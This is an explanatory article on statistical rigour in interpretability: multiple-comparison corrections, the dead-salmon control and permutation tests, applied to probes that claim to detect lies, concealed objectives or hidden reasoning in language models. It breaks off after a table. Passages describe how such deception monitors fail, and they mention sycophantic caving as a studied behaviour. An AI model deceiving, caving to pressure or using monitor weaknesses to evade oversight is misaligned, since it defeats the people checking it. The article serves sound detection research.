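# Replication standards and look-elsewhere corrections for claimed detections of hidden features in AI models

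## What it means to detect a hidden feature, and how a search produces false ones

In AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, a hidden feature is a property of a model that its ordinary output does not show, so researchers infer it from the model's internals or other indirect signs. It may be a concept the network represents, a concealed objective, or reasoning that never appears in the text. Safety researchers look for such features because output alone can be ambiguous. For example, a model may produce the same false statement whether it lacks the correct information or has it.

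Researchers can look for hidden features in an enormous number of places in a language model, and a large enough search will produce impressive results even when there is nothing to find. A reported sign of a hidden feature is therefore only a candidate detection until someone corrects it for the size of the search, replicates it, or tests it by intervention.

### Reading a model from the inside

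A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activations, that holds the results of the computation so far. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, none of them labeled.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations contain a signal meaning "this statement is false". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They recorded the activations at the end of each statement and trained probes on them. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The plainest version takes the average activations over true statements, μ⁺, and over false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

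θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The vector θ points from "false" towards "true", and the probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along θ. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" or "x is smaller than y") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar classifier that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and reached 94% on a test set of lies and truths.

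High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved from FALSE to TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a vector from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A steering effect does not by itself establish what the vector represents. A vector from text with no factual content, which separated likely from unlikely final words, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same two tests, although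 the matching probe was poor at classifying truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the cause may lie in the vocabulary statements, where the true sentences are nearly always also the probable ones.

Probing requires the researcher to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not. They address a problem that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, illustrated with a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

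**x** ≈ **b** + Σ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is the direction of entry i, and fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that entry is active. Each entry is called a latent, and nearly all latents are inactive, with fᵢ(**x**) equal to zero, on any given input. Bricken and colleagues expanded 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. A researcher with such a dictionary can run true and false statements through the model and look for a latent that is active only on the false ones.

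A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. Marks and Tegmark took a step towards identifying one by copying activations from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" into a run on the same sentence about Chicago, one layer and one token at a time, to see which copies changed the model's verdict on whether the sentence was true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats a description of what a component does as a hypothesis, which the researcher must then validate in a separate step.

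### Three kinds of claim

The most modest claim is that a model represents a concept. The usual evidence is a probe that classifies unseen examples, ideally on topics and sentence forms absent from the probe's training data, with steering as a supplement. Results are mixed even for this claim. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early truth probes failed on negated statements and that adding a premise before a statement could change a probe's output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the mixed results by proposing that some directions track truth across many domains and others only within one.

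Showing that a model has a concealed objective, or is deceiving its user, requires more than finding a signal inside it. A signal that separates true statements from false ones would do so no matter who wrote them, so it would be a useful input to a lie detector but not a lie detector by itself, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes. To lie, the model must also assert something it believes to be false, so identifying a lie requires a working definition of belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026) accepts several grounds for attributing a belief to a model, including that the model did well in training on material it could have predicted only by absorbing the fact in question.

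Evidence for these claims usually comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have the hidden property. The training does not always work. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) found that existing organisms often could not be verified to believe the opposite of what they said, which made earlier positive and negative results hard to interpret. They built 13 new organisms and checked the models' written reasoning for the hidden beliefs. They still concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

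Other claims concern a process, such as reasoning the model does without writing it down. Researchers typically support these claims by pointing to a mismatch between the written reasoning and what actually changes the answer, or by interpreting intermediate activations. This evidence is weak without an intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work on models that reason in activations instead of words, where the supposed intermediate thoughts often did not cause the answers.

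### Errors and controls

A researcher might test whether one latent is more active on false statements than on true ones. The null hypothesis is that there is no difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A researcher who claims a detection whenever p is below 0.05 will do so in 5% of the cases where there is no difference. These detections are false positives. A false negative is a feature that is present but goes undetected. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports false negatives in truth probes, which can fail even when a linear classifier could still recover the truth from the same activations.

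Controls show how often a method detects a feature that is absent or misses one that is present. In a negative control, the researcher runs the whole procedure where the feature is known to be absent, for instance after randomly shuffling the true and false labels. In a positive control, the feature is known to be present. Without a positive control, a search that finds no deception is weak evidence that there is none, since the method might have missed it.

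Reproduction, replication and reanalysis are also distinct ways of checking a published result. A reproduction reruns the same analysis on the same material. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) did something close to this before using a published deception probe on new models. It rebuilt the probe for the original model, with the same layer and training set, to check its own code. A replication repeats the study with new data or models, for example by running the Marks and Tegmark experiment on models outside the LLaMA-2 family. A reanalysis draws a new conclusion from the same result or design. The Marks and Tegmark result is open to one because, as they acknowledged, their simple statements could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

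### The dead salmon

The best-known negative control in brain imaging used a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the fish in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The software divided the scanned volume into small blocks, called voxels, and tested each for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods.

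With a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared active, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Even at this threshold, 8,064 tests produce about eight false positives on average. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and routine image smoothing spreads it further, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like a brain region. Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, one limiting the chance of any false positive and the other limiting the expected share of false positives among the results. No voxels remained active under either correction, even at a lenient setting of 0.25.

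The dead salmon scan shows that a common procedure could return a publishable-looking result from a subject with no brain activity, though one scan cannot measure how often brain imaging errs. In the 2010 journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that roughly 25 to 40% of the 2008 papers using this kind of analysis in five journals reported no correction. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he wanted to persuade that minority to adopt basic corrections.

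### The same arithmetic in a language model

A dictionary of latents is a larger search volume than a salmon. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with nominal sizes from 16,000 latents to a million. The size that researchers label "16K" is exactly 16,384, as the settings in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) confirm. If a researcher tests every latent for a link with falsehood at the 0.05 level, and no latent has one, the expected number of false positives is

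16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819.

This average holds even if the latents are not independent of one another, as long as each p-value is accurate. At 0.001, the threshold used in the salmon study, about 16 false positives would remain. *Gemma Scope 2* covers three sites in each layer, so with dictionaries of this size, a model with 30 layers would have about 1.5 million latents and produce about 74,000 false positives at 0.05. A result that would be surprising in one latent chosen in advance should be expected somewhere in a search this large. This is the look-elsewhere effect, and a researcher ignores it by picking the most striking latent and reporting its p-value as though it were the only one tested.

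### How a false detection arises

Searching many places produces false detections, which the corrections in the salmon study address directly. Choices the analyst makes after seeing results also produce them, and these are harder to count because most never appear in the paper. Bennett and colleagues complained of researchers who chose which comparisons to correct based on the results. Work on language models adds more choices, such as the layer, prompt, token position and metric. *Censored LLMs* used layer 47 for one model and layer 20 for another, chosen after a sweep, with a different training prompt for each. Such tuning is harmless if the final score comes from separate data. Otherwise, the winning setting's score is partly due to luck, as is the score of a latent the researcher selected because it best separated those same examples.

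The third source of false detections is a real signal that has been mislabeled. Because the signal is real, more data make it more significant, and no correction for multiple tests will remove it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in eight published truth and lie probes. They collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models, which replied either as the default assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther. They scored each probe by AUROC, which is 1 when the probe ranks every truthful answer above every false one, 0.5 when it does no better than chance, and 0 when it ranks every false answer above every truthful one.

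On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a role-play instruction and no true answer did, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play instruction, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33. How damaging this is depends partly on whether a role-played falsehood counts as a lie. They count it as one, but a reader who does not might say that a probe that tracked the character's beliefs was working correctly.

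In a second test, which avoids the dispute, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, and a wrong one, 11, appears in square brackets. Eight of the nine probe variants scored between 0.03 and 0.39, rating wrong answers that followed the bracket instruction as more truthful than correct answers that didn't. The ninth scored 0.96, but it had ranked the original role-play answers in nearly reverse order. Most of these probes had largely picked up compliance with instructions, which went together with truth in their training data.

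Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included correct answers that broke an instruction, and it scored 0.98 with the shared role-play instruction. But removing the known confusions may not be enough. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" passed the bracket test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 on the role-play answers, and nobody has yet identified why.

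## Correcting for the number of places searched

Bennett and colleagues found no active voxels in the salmon once they corrected for the number of tests. The standard corrections all set a stricter threshold for each test as the search grows, but they differ in how strict it is and in which error they limit. They rest on the distinction between local and global p-values. If there is nothing to find, the local p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong at one place chosen in advance, and the global p-value is the chance of such a result anywhere in the search. The gap between them depends on how many places the researcher searched and how closely the results at those places are correlated.

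### Limiting the chance of any false positive

Suppose a researcher runs m independent tests and there is no real effect in any of them. Each test avoids a p-value below α with probability 1 − α, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, is therefore 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. The same reasoning converts a local p-value into a global one:

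p_global = 1 − (1 − p_local)ᵐ

A search for a truth probe over 32 layers, 5 token positions and 4 prompt templates involves 640 tests. If the best setting has a local p-value of 0.001, the global p-value is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁰, or about 0.47. This means a search this size would produce a result this good almost half the time even if there were nothing to find.

The Šidák correction solves the formula for the per-test threshold. To keep the family-wise error rate at 0.05 across m tests, the researcher tests each setting at 1 − 0.95^(1/m), which is 0.0000801 for 640 tests. The Bonferroni correction uses 0.05/m, which is 0.0000781. The thresholds are nearly the same, but Bonferroni does not require independent tests, because the probability of at least one false positive can never exceed the sum of the individual tests' false-positive probabilities. For m tests at 0.05/m, that sum is 0.05.

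The Bonferroni correction can be much too strict when tests overlap. In the extreme case, all 640 settings would measure the same signal in the same examples and give identical p-values. The search would then amount to a single test, so the global p-value would equal the local one, 0.001. The Bonferroni correction would still multiply it by 640, giving 0.64.

Holm's procedure keeps every result that Bonferroni keeps, and sometimes more, without any new assumption. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The probability of any false positive is still at most α. Suppose that m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true null, at least m₀ tests remain, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires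 one of the m₀ true nulls to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, and the probability of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

### Limiting the share of false positives

A researcher who wants a shortlist of latents for further experiments may accept some false positives if they make up a small share of the list. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. To keep it at or below q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m, and declares the k smallest p-values positive.

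The threshold comes from estimating the share of false positives among the accepted results. If the researcher accepts every p-value below t, the m tests will produce at most about mt false positives on average. If k results pass, roughly mt/k of them are false positives, so keeping that share below q requires t to be at most kq/m. A p-value that misses the threshold for its rank still counts if a larger p-value meets its own threshold.

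Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent and under some forms of positive correlation. Benjamini-Yekutieli controls it under any dependence, because it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. That sum is 2.28 for five tests and about 10.3 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, which is a severe correction if the researcher suspects only mild correlation.

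The table applies the procedures to five p-values, with α and q both set to 0.05. Each cell gives the threshold for that rank and whether the result is kept.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0100, kept | 0.0100, kept | 0.0100, kept | 0.0044, kept |
| 0.008 | 0.0100, kept | 0.0125, kept | 0.0200, kept | 0.0088, kept |
| 0.012 | 0.0100, dropped | 0.0167, kept | 0.0300, kept | 0.0131, kept |
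| 0.038 | 0.0100, dropped | 0.0250, dropped | 0.0400, kept | 0.0175, dropped |
| 0.20 | 0.0100, dropped | 0.0500, dropped | 0.0500, dropped | 0.0219, dropped |

Bonferroni and Šidák (threshold 0.0102) keep the same two results, Holm keeps three and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. The data are identical in every column, so readers who see only "significant after correction" also need to know which correction was used.

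### The look-elsewhere effect in particle physics

Physicists face the same problem when they search for particles of unknown mass. A new particle would appear as a bump in a smooth spectrum, but a random fluctuation can look like a bump too. Physicists compute a statistic q at each possible mass, which measures how much better the data fit a model with a bump there than a model with background alone. A Bonferroni correction for the number of masses tested is too strict when neighbouring masses use mostly the same data, because checking twice as many masses doubles the penalty but adds few new chances for a fluctuation.

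Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, counted upcrossings, the points where a plot of q against mass rises through a chosen height c. This count does not depend on how finely the physicist divides the range. If the curve's highest point is above c, then the curve either began above c or rose through c at least once. The probability that the maximum exceeds c is therefore at most the probability that q exceeds c at the starting point plus the expected number of upcrossings.

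At the heights that matter for a discovery, upcrossings are too rare to count in a small simulation. But for a statistic with one degree of freedom, meaning one that behaves like the square of a standard normal variable when there is no signal, earlier work by the statistician Robert Davies shows that the expected number falls in proportion to exp(−c/2). It is enough to count upcrossings at a low level, c₀, and extrapolate:

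p_global ≤ p_local + N(c₀) exp(−(c − c₀)/2)

Here c is the largest observed value of q, and N(c₀) is the average number of upcrossings of c₀ in data simulated without a signal.

In their example, Gross and Vitells simulated 100 spectra with no particle and found an average of 4.34 upcrossings at c₀ = 0.5. Suppose the real data then had a peak of c = 16, which is four standard deviations, or 4σ. The local p-value is 0.000063. Adding the second term, 4.34 × exp(−7.75), gives a global p-value of at most about 0.0019. The ratio of the global to the local p-value, which physicists call the trial factor, is about 31. Gross and Vitells checked the bound against roughly a million simulated spectra, and it matched closely for high peaks. They estimated that establishing a 5σ result without the bound would take around ten million simulations.

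The trial factor can vary within a given search. In the same example, it grows roughly in line with the height of the peak, because the search picks the best mass within each region of the spectrum as well as the best region. Researchers can also disagree about the size of the correction. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar with Mass around 151 GeV"* (2021) recalculated the significance of a claimed particle signal and found 4.1σ locally but 3.5σ globally. This gives a trial factor of about 12, whereas the original claim used 5. The comment adds that the choice of tests and datasets introduced further look-elsewhere effects that nobody could calculate.

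### Is a search inside a model smooth enough?

Interpretability researchers discuss the same problem under other names and seem to use the physicists' term rarely or never. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows correlations between sentiment and the activations of an untrained network, discusses them in terms of multiple comparisons, and expects a standard correction to remove them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses the term "multiple testing problem" and warns that, in a dictionary of 32,000 latents, most of those that appear to track sentiment may be false positives. It uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents, as controls. The different names matter little, but the physicists' shortcut does not work for most searches inside a model.

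The Gross-Vitells bound requires a statistic that varies continuously along an ordered range and follows the assumed distribution at every point. Neither the latents in a dictionary nor prompt templates have a natural order. Latent 4,071 is no more similar to latent 4,072 than to any other, so renumbering the latents would change the number of upcrossings.

Layers have an order, and neighbouring layers usually give similar results because each one modifies the activations it receives. But a model with 32 layers has only 32 points, and the researcher cannot add points between them, as a physicist could by using a finer grid. *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* (2022) found that a coarse grid misses upcrossings and so makes N(c₀) too small for the underlying curve. *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect* (2016) advises choosing c₀ high enough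 that the grid spacing barely affects the count, yet low enough that a small simulation can estimate it. With only 32 tests, simpler methods are practical, so there is little reason to extrapolate.

The bound does suit a search over directions. Suppose a researcher takes two directions in activation space, scales them so that their scores are independent standard normal variables when there is nothing to find, and tests every direction in the plane between them for a correlation with truth. Bonferroni is useless here because there are infinitely many directions, but q varies smoothly with the angle. Over half a turn, after which the directions repeat with their signs flipped, q rises through a level c at most once, and the expected number of upcrossings is exp(−c/2). For a local p-value of 0.001, c is 10.83 and the bound gives 0.0055. The exact global p-value is 0.0045, so searching infinitely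 many directions raises the p-value by a factor of only about 4.5. This exact value follows from the best direction's q being the sum of two squared normal variables. The bound is 0.001 higher because it allows for q already being above c at the starting edge of the search range, and a full circle of directions has no such edge.

Even where the statistic is smooth, the assumptions behind the extrapolation are weakest for the most extreme results. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports a trial factor of about 125 and good agreement with simulation, but for this reason treats the Gross-Vitells value only as an upper bound.

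### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test on the maximum avoids both the counting of tests and the assumption of smoothness. Take a researcher with activations from 500 true and 500 false statements and a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a test statistic for every latent and note the largest.
2. Shuffle the true and false labels among the statements, leaving the activations untouched.
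3. Recompute the statistic for every latent with the shuffled labels, and record only the largest.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times.

The global p-value of the best latent is

p_global = (1 + number of shuffles whose maximum is at least the observed one) / (B + 1)

The researcher can compare each of the other latents with the same list of maxima. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

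The method handles correlated latents because each shuffle keeps all 16,384 of a statement's activations together. If 50 latents are near copies of each other, they rise and fall together in every shuffle and contribute about one chance of a high maximum, whereas Bonferroni would count all 50. The researcher does not have to estimate the correlations or even know that they exist.

The statistics must be on a common scale, or the noisiest latents will produce nearly every maximum. The shuffled units must be interchangeable if there is nothing to find. If the dataset has 20 tokens from each statement, the researcher must shuffle whole statements, because tokens within a statement resemble each other and shuffling them separately would make chance results look rarer than they are. The researcher must also repeat any tuning that used the labels, such as choosing a layer, for every shuffle.

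Physicists follow that last rule in their broadest searches. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a search at the Tevatron collider that scanned 5,036 mass distributions. The search program found the strongest bump in each, and the physicists then ran it on simulated data without a signal to learn how strong the best bump across all the distributions would be by chance. In searches for hidden features in AI models, shuffled labels serve the same purpose as the simulated data.

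The test cannot distinguish a signal for truth from a signal for something that accompanies truth in the dataset, because shuffling breaks the link between the activations and both. The probes that von Klinski and colleagues found to track compliance with instructions would pass it easily.

The smallest p-value that B shuffles can produce is 1/(B + 1). With 999 shuffles it is 0.001, which is easily low enough for a global p-value. A researcher who instead computes a separate permutation p-value for each latent and then applies Bonferroni needs far more shuffles per latent. The threshold is then 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, so B + 1 must be at least 327,680. Even with that many shuffles, a latent passes only if none of them matches the observed result. With 10,000 shuffles, no latent could pass, however strong its signal.

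Benjamini-Hochberg needs fewer permutations when many latents have strong signals. If 100 latents do, the threshold at rank 100 is 100 times higher than at rank 1, and about 3,300 permutations are enough to reach it. For a claim about a single latent, using the maximum statistic across latents takes less compute.

### Which tests belong together

Every correction that counts tests needs a value of m, but no formula determines that value. Grosso and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in physics. A graduate student might count only the mass range in one analysis, the head of a search programme might count every analysis in it, and the laboratory's director could in principle count every experiment. A 3σ fluctuation that is notable to the student can therefore be unremarkable to someone responsible for hundreds of searches.

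Researchers can disagree about how much of the search range to count even within one analysis. Before the discovery of the Higgs boson, an earlier collider had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. Leaving that region out of the count would have reduced the correction, but Grosso and colleagues favour including it because most physicists would still have claimed a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. Similarly, early layers where a pilot study found nothing still belong in the count if the researcher would have reported a striking result from them.

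Physicists conventionally correct for the search as the analyst defines it and rely on the 5σ discovery threshold to cover any searching that the definition leaves out. Grosso and colleagues consider a global p-value incomplete unless the analyst says which definition it uses. Studies of language models that test at 0.05 don't have that margin, so the choice of which tests to correct for together can determine whether a result counts as significant.

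In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model reasons without being told to show its steps. They gave each question to two versions of the model Qwen3-4B under three prompts: one asking for step-by-step reasoning, one asking for only the answer, and one neutral. They used six measurements, such as how uncertain the model was about each next token, to score whether its behaviour under the neutral prompt was closer to the step-by-step run or the answer-only run. A positive score means it was closer to the step-by-step run, which they consider consistent with hidden reasoning but not proof of it.

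Their primary family had sixteen cells, one for each combination of two model versions, two software and hardware set-ups, and four sets of 50 questions. Two of the question sets, one-step arithmetic and factual lookup, were negative controls that should need no extended reasoning. Seven cells were significant at 0.05 without correction, and six remained so after Holm. The cell that lost significance was a negative control, arithmetic on the instruction-tuned version, with p = 0.046. This was the seventh-smallest p-value of the sixteen, so Holm multiplies it by 10 and gives 0.46. All four cells for grade-school maths problems remained significant, the weakest at 0.0025.

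Correction removed a significant result from the negative control, where there should have been none. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers hope that a negative control will not be significant, and correction makes that outcome more likely. Singh and colleagues warn that a non-significant score is not evidence of a score of zero. All eight control scores were positive, ranging from 0.05 to 0.58, against 1.41 to 1.87 for the maths problems. The cells share models and questions, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence, but a small upward bias in the score would produce this pattern, and the Holm correction would not reveal it.

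Those scores already adjust for the length of the model's output. Without that adjustment, five of the eight controls were significantly positive, and all five would remain significant after a Holm correction across all eight, because output length really differed between the prompts.

The grouping did change a verdict in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), which audited a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. One experiment moved an instruction about answer format, such as "reply with only the letter", from the user's objection into the original question. On the same 36 questions, this increased caving by 19.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and reduced it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. The difference between the models had a p-value of 0.0059.

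Gupta and colleagues applied Holm to three families. The Holm columns below give their results, and the Benjamini-Hochberg columns follow from the same ranks.

| Family | Tests | Rank of 0.0059 | Holm threshold | Holm verdict | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary hypotheses | 6 | 4 | 0.0167 | survives | 0.0333 | survives |
| Instruction-position experiment | 13 | 2 | 0.0042 | fails | 0.0077 | survives |
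| Every contrast in the main analysis | 41 | 18 | 0.0021 | fails | 0.0220 | survives |

They adopted the family of six. They argue that the family of 41 treats a repeat of an earlier test as a new hypothesis and gives a control the same weight as a main claim, so a team that checked its work more thoroughly would face a stricter threshold. This objection is reasonable. With the same three stronger results ahead of it, the p-value of 0.0059 would remain significant under Holm's correction even in a family of 11 tests, but not in a larger one.

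The family of 13 is harder to dismiss, because those 13 tests make up the experiment that produced the claim. The defence of the smaller family relies on the purpose of each test rather than on a commitment made before the results came in. A reader who wants to guard against a flexible choice of family therefore has reason to prefer a larger one.

Much of the disagreement is about which error to limit. The result fails if the aim is to avoid even one false positive among the 41 contrasts, but it passes in any of the three families if a 5% share of false positives is tolerable and the dependence between tests is mild. (The Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold over all 41 is 0.0051, which the result's p-value of 0.0059 narrowly misses.) Gupta and colleagues also ran a version with free-form answers and again found a difference between models, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.0475. That version compared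 a different pair of models, so it supports the general claim that the effect depends on the model but does not repeat the original contrast.

Authors can at least report how they grouped their tests. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whether attaching an uninformative image makes a model more likely to refuse a harmless request. They declared their families of tests and labelled each table as a primary test, a replication, a scan used to select a model, or an exploratory follow-up. On one model, a line drawing raised refusals by 10 points (p = 0.021) in the first run and by 9 points (p = 0.064) in a larger one. The similar estimates mean the larger run did not refute the effect, but it did show that the single p-value of 0.021 was weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues now treat that model as close to showing no effect. Labels like theirs stop readers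 from mistaking exploratory results for planned tests, but authors can still choose a family by its results unless they fix it before the analysis.

### Tests that never reach the paper

No correction can account for tests that the researcher ran and left out of m. Suppose the researcher with 640 probe settings reports only the best layer and template, and corrects for the five token positions shown in the figure. Bonferroni turns the local p-value of 0.001 into 0.005, which looks convincing, but the global p-value for the whole search is about 0.47. Because the paper's arithmetic is correct, a reader could discover that its conclusion is wrong only from a record of every setting tried.

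The search can also extend over time. A researcher who adds prompts and rechecks the p-value until it falls below 0.05 has several chances of a false positive, even when testing a single latent. Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect and point to e-values, an alternative to p-values that stays valid no matter when the researcher stops.

Some searches leave no list of tests. Training a probe on the 2,304 activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B searches a 2,304-dimensional space for the direction that best fits the labels. Grosso and colleagues describe the same problem with machine-learning searches in physics, where a flexible model can fit fluctuations anywhere in the data and the size of the hidden search depends on the model's design. Scoring the probe on separate data corrects for the search over directions. Retraining it each time the labels are shuffled gives a valid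 p-value but takes much more computation. If the researcher trains 640 probes and reports the best one's score on the separate data, the correction for 640 still applies.

### True features missed

A stricter threshold also rejects more real signals. Suppose a latent responds to false statements strongly enough that the test statistic would average four standard errors over repeated experiments. A researcher who had named this latent in advance would detect it at the 0.05 level about 98% of the time. In a search over 16,384 latents, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.67, and the same latent passes only about 25% of the time.

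If the dictionary contains 100 such latents and the tests are independent, Bonferroni finds about 25 of them, with little risk of any false positive. Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 finds about 60 of them, along with about three false positives. The extra detections are usually worth the false positives when every candidate will go on to further experiments. They may not be when the goal is to claim publicly that one particular latent reveals deception, because the procedure doesn't identify which detections are false.

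Singh and colleagues recomputed their score on the maths problems for all 63 combinations of the six measurements. Across the two models and two set-ups, 84 to 90% of the combinations were significant before correction. The Holm correction reduced this to 65 to 84%, while the Benjamini-Hochberg correction left the range unchanged.

Researchers can recover some of the lost sensitivity by searching fewer places, as long as they choose them without looking at the labels. They can remove latents that are inactive on every statement, but removing those that show no difference between true and false statements would bring the original problem back. They can also collect more data. The expected test statistic grows with the square root of the number of examples, so with 1.9 times as many statements, the latent in the example would pass Bonferroni about 80% of the time. New statements for a language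 model usually cost far less than extra hours in a brain scanner, which weakens the argument that correction sacrifices too much sensitivity.

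## Running the method on networks with nothing to find

Shuffling the labels shows what a search would produce by chance, but it doesn't change the network, so it cannot show whether the result depends on training. To test that, a researcher can replace the network, usually with one that has the same architecture but random weights and so has learned nothing. The researcher runs the whole detection procedure on the substitute, including the choice of layer, the tuning and the scoring, and compares the result with the trained network's. A substitute that lacks the claimed feature but goes through the same analysis is called a computational null.

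Interpretability researchers can build hundreds of networks that match a trained model in everything except what it has learned, often with little more compute than it takes to run the model again on the same text. Nobody can do this with a living brain, so Bennett and colleagues used a dead fish.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with a minimal example using BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. At every layer they computed principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most, and tested each one for a correlation with sentiment. Some components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out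 sentences better than chance.

A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.113 is enough for p = 0.05, although it accounts for only 1.3% of the variance. A researcher who tested 50 components at each of 12 layers would expect about 30 of the 600 to pass this threshold by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 600 tests would raise the required correlation to about 0.225. The paper left its correlations uncorrected to imitate the salmon study.

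The same correction does not remove the probe's success, because the probe can use a real signal. BERT begins by giving each token in its vocabulary a vector, called an embedding. In the untrained network these vectors are random, but a given token always has the same one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the later layers left the embeddings unchanged. The average for a sentence of T tokens would then be

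**h** = (1/T) Σ n_w **e**_w

where n_w is the number of times token w occurs and **e**_w is its embedding. Random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular to each other. If a probe gives each token a sentiment score s_w and uses the direction θ = Σ s_w **e**_w, its output is therefore close to (1/T) Σ n_w s_w, which is the sentence's average word score. The probe can learn that "awful" counts against a film and "superb" counts in its favour without any help from the network.

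Random layers distort this signal but do not erase it, so the probe beats guessing. More reviews would make its success more significant, and a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would only multiply its p-value by 12. But guessing is the wrong comparison for a claim about what BERT has learned.

### Random networks as the baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher applies the method to each random network, records a score such as probe accuracy, and computes a p-value with the permutation formula from the previous section, counting random networks instead of shuffles. In the paper, this test was applied to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

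| Property | Network and data | Against a naive baseline | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 IMDb sentences | Every layer far above guessing | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 news sentences | Above always guessing the commonest tag | Only the middle layers above, with much smaller effects |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160m, place names | Embeddings about 100 standard deviations above guessing | Final layers about 25 standard deviations above |

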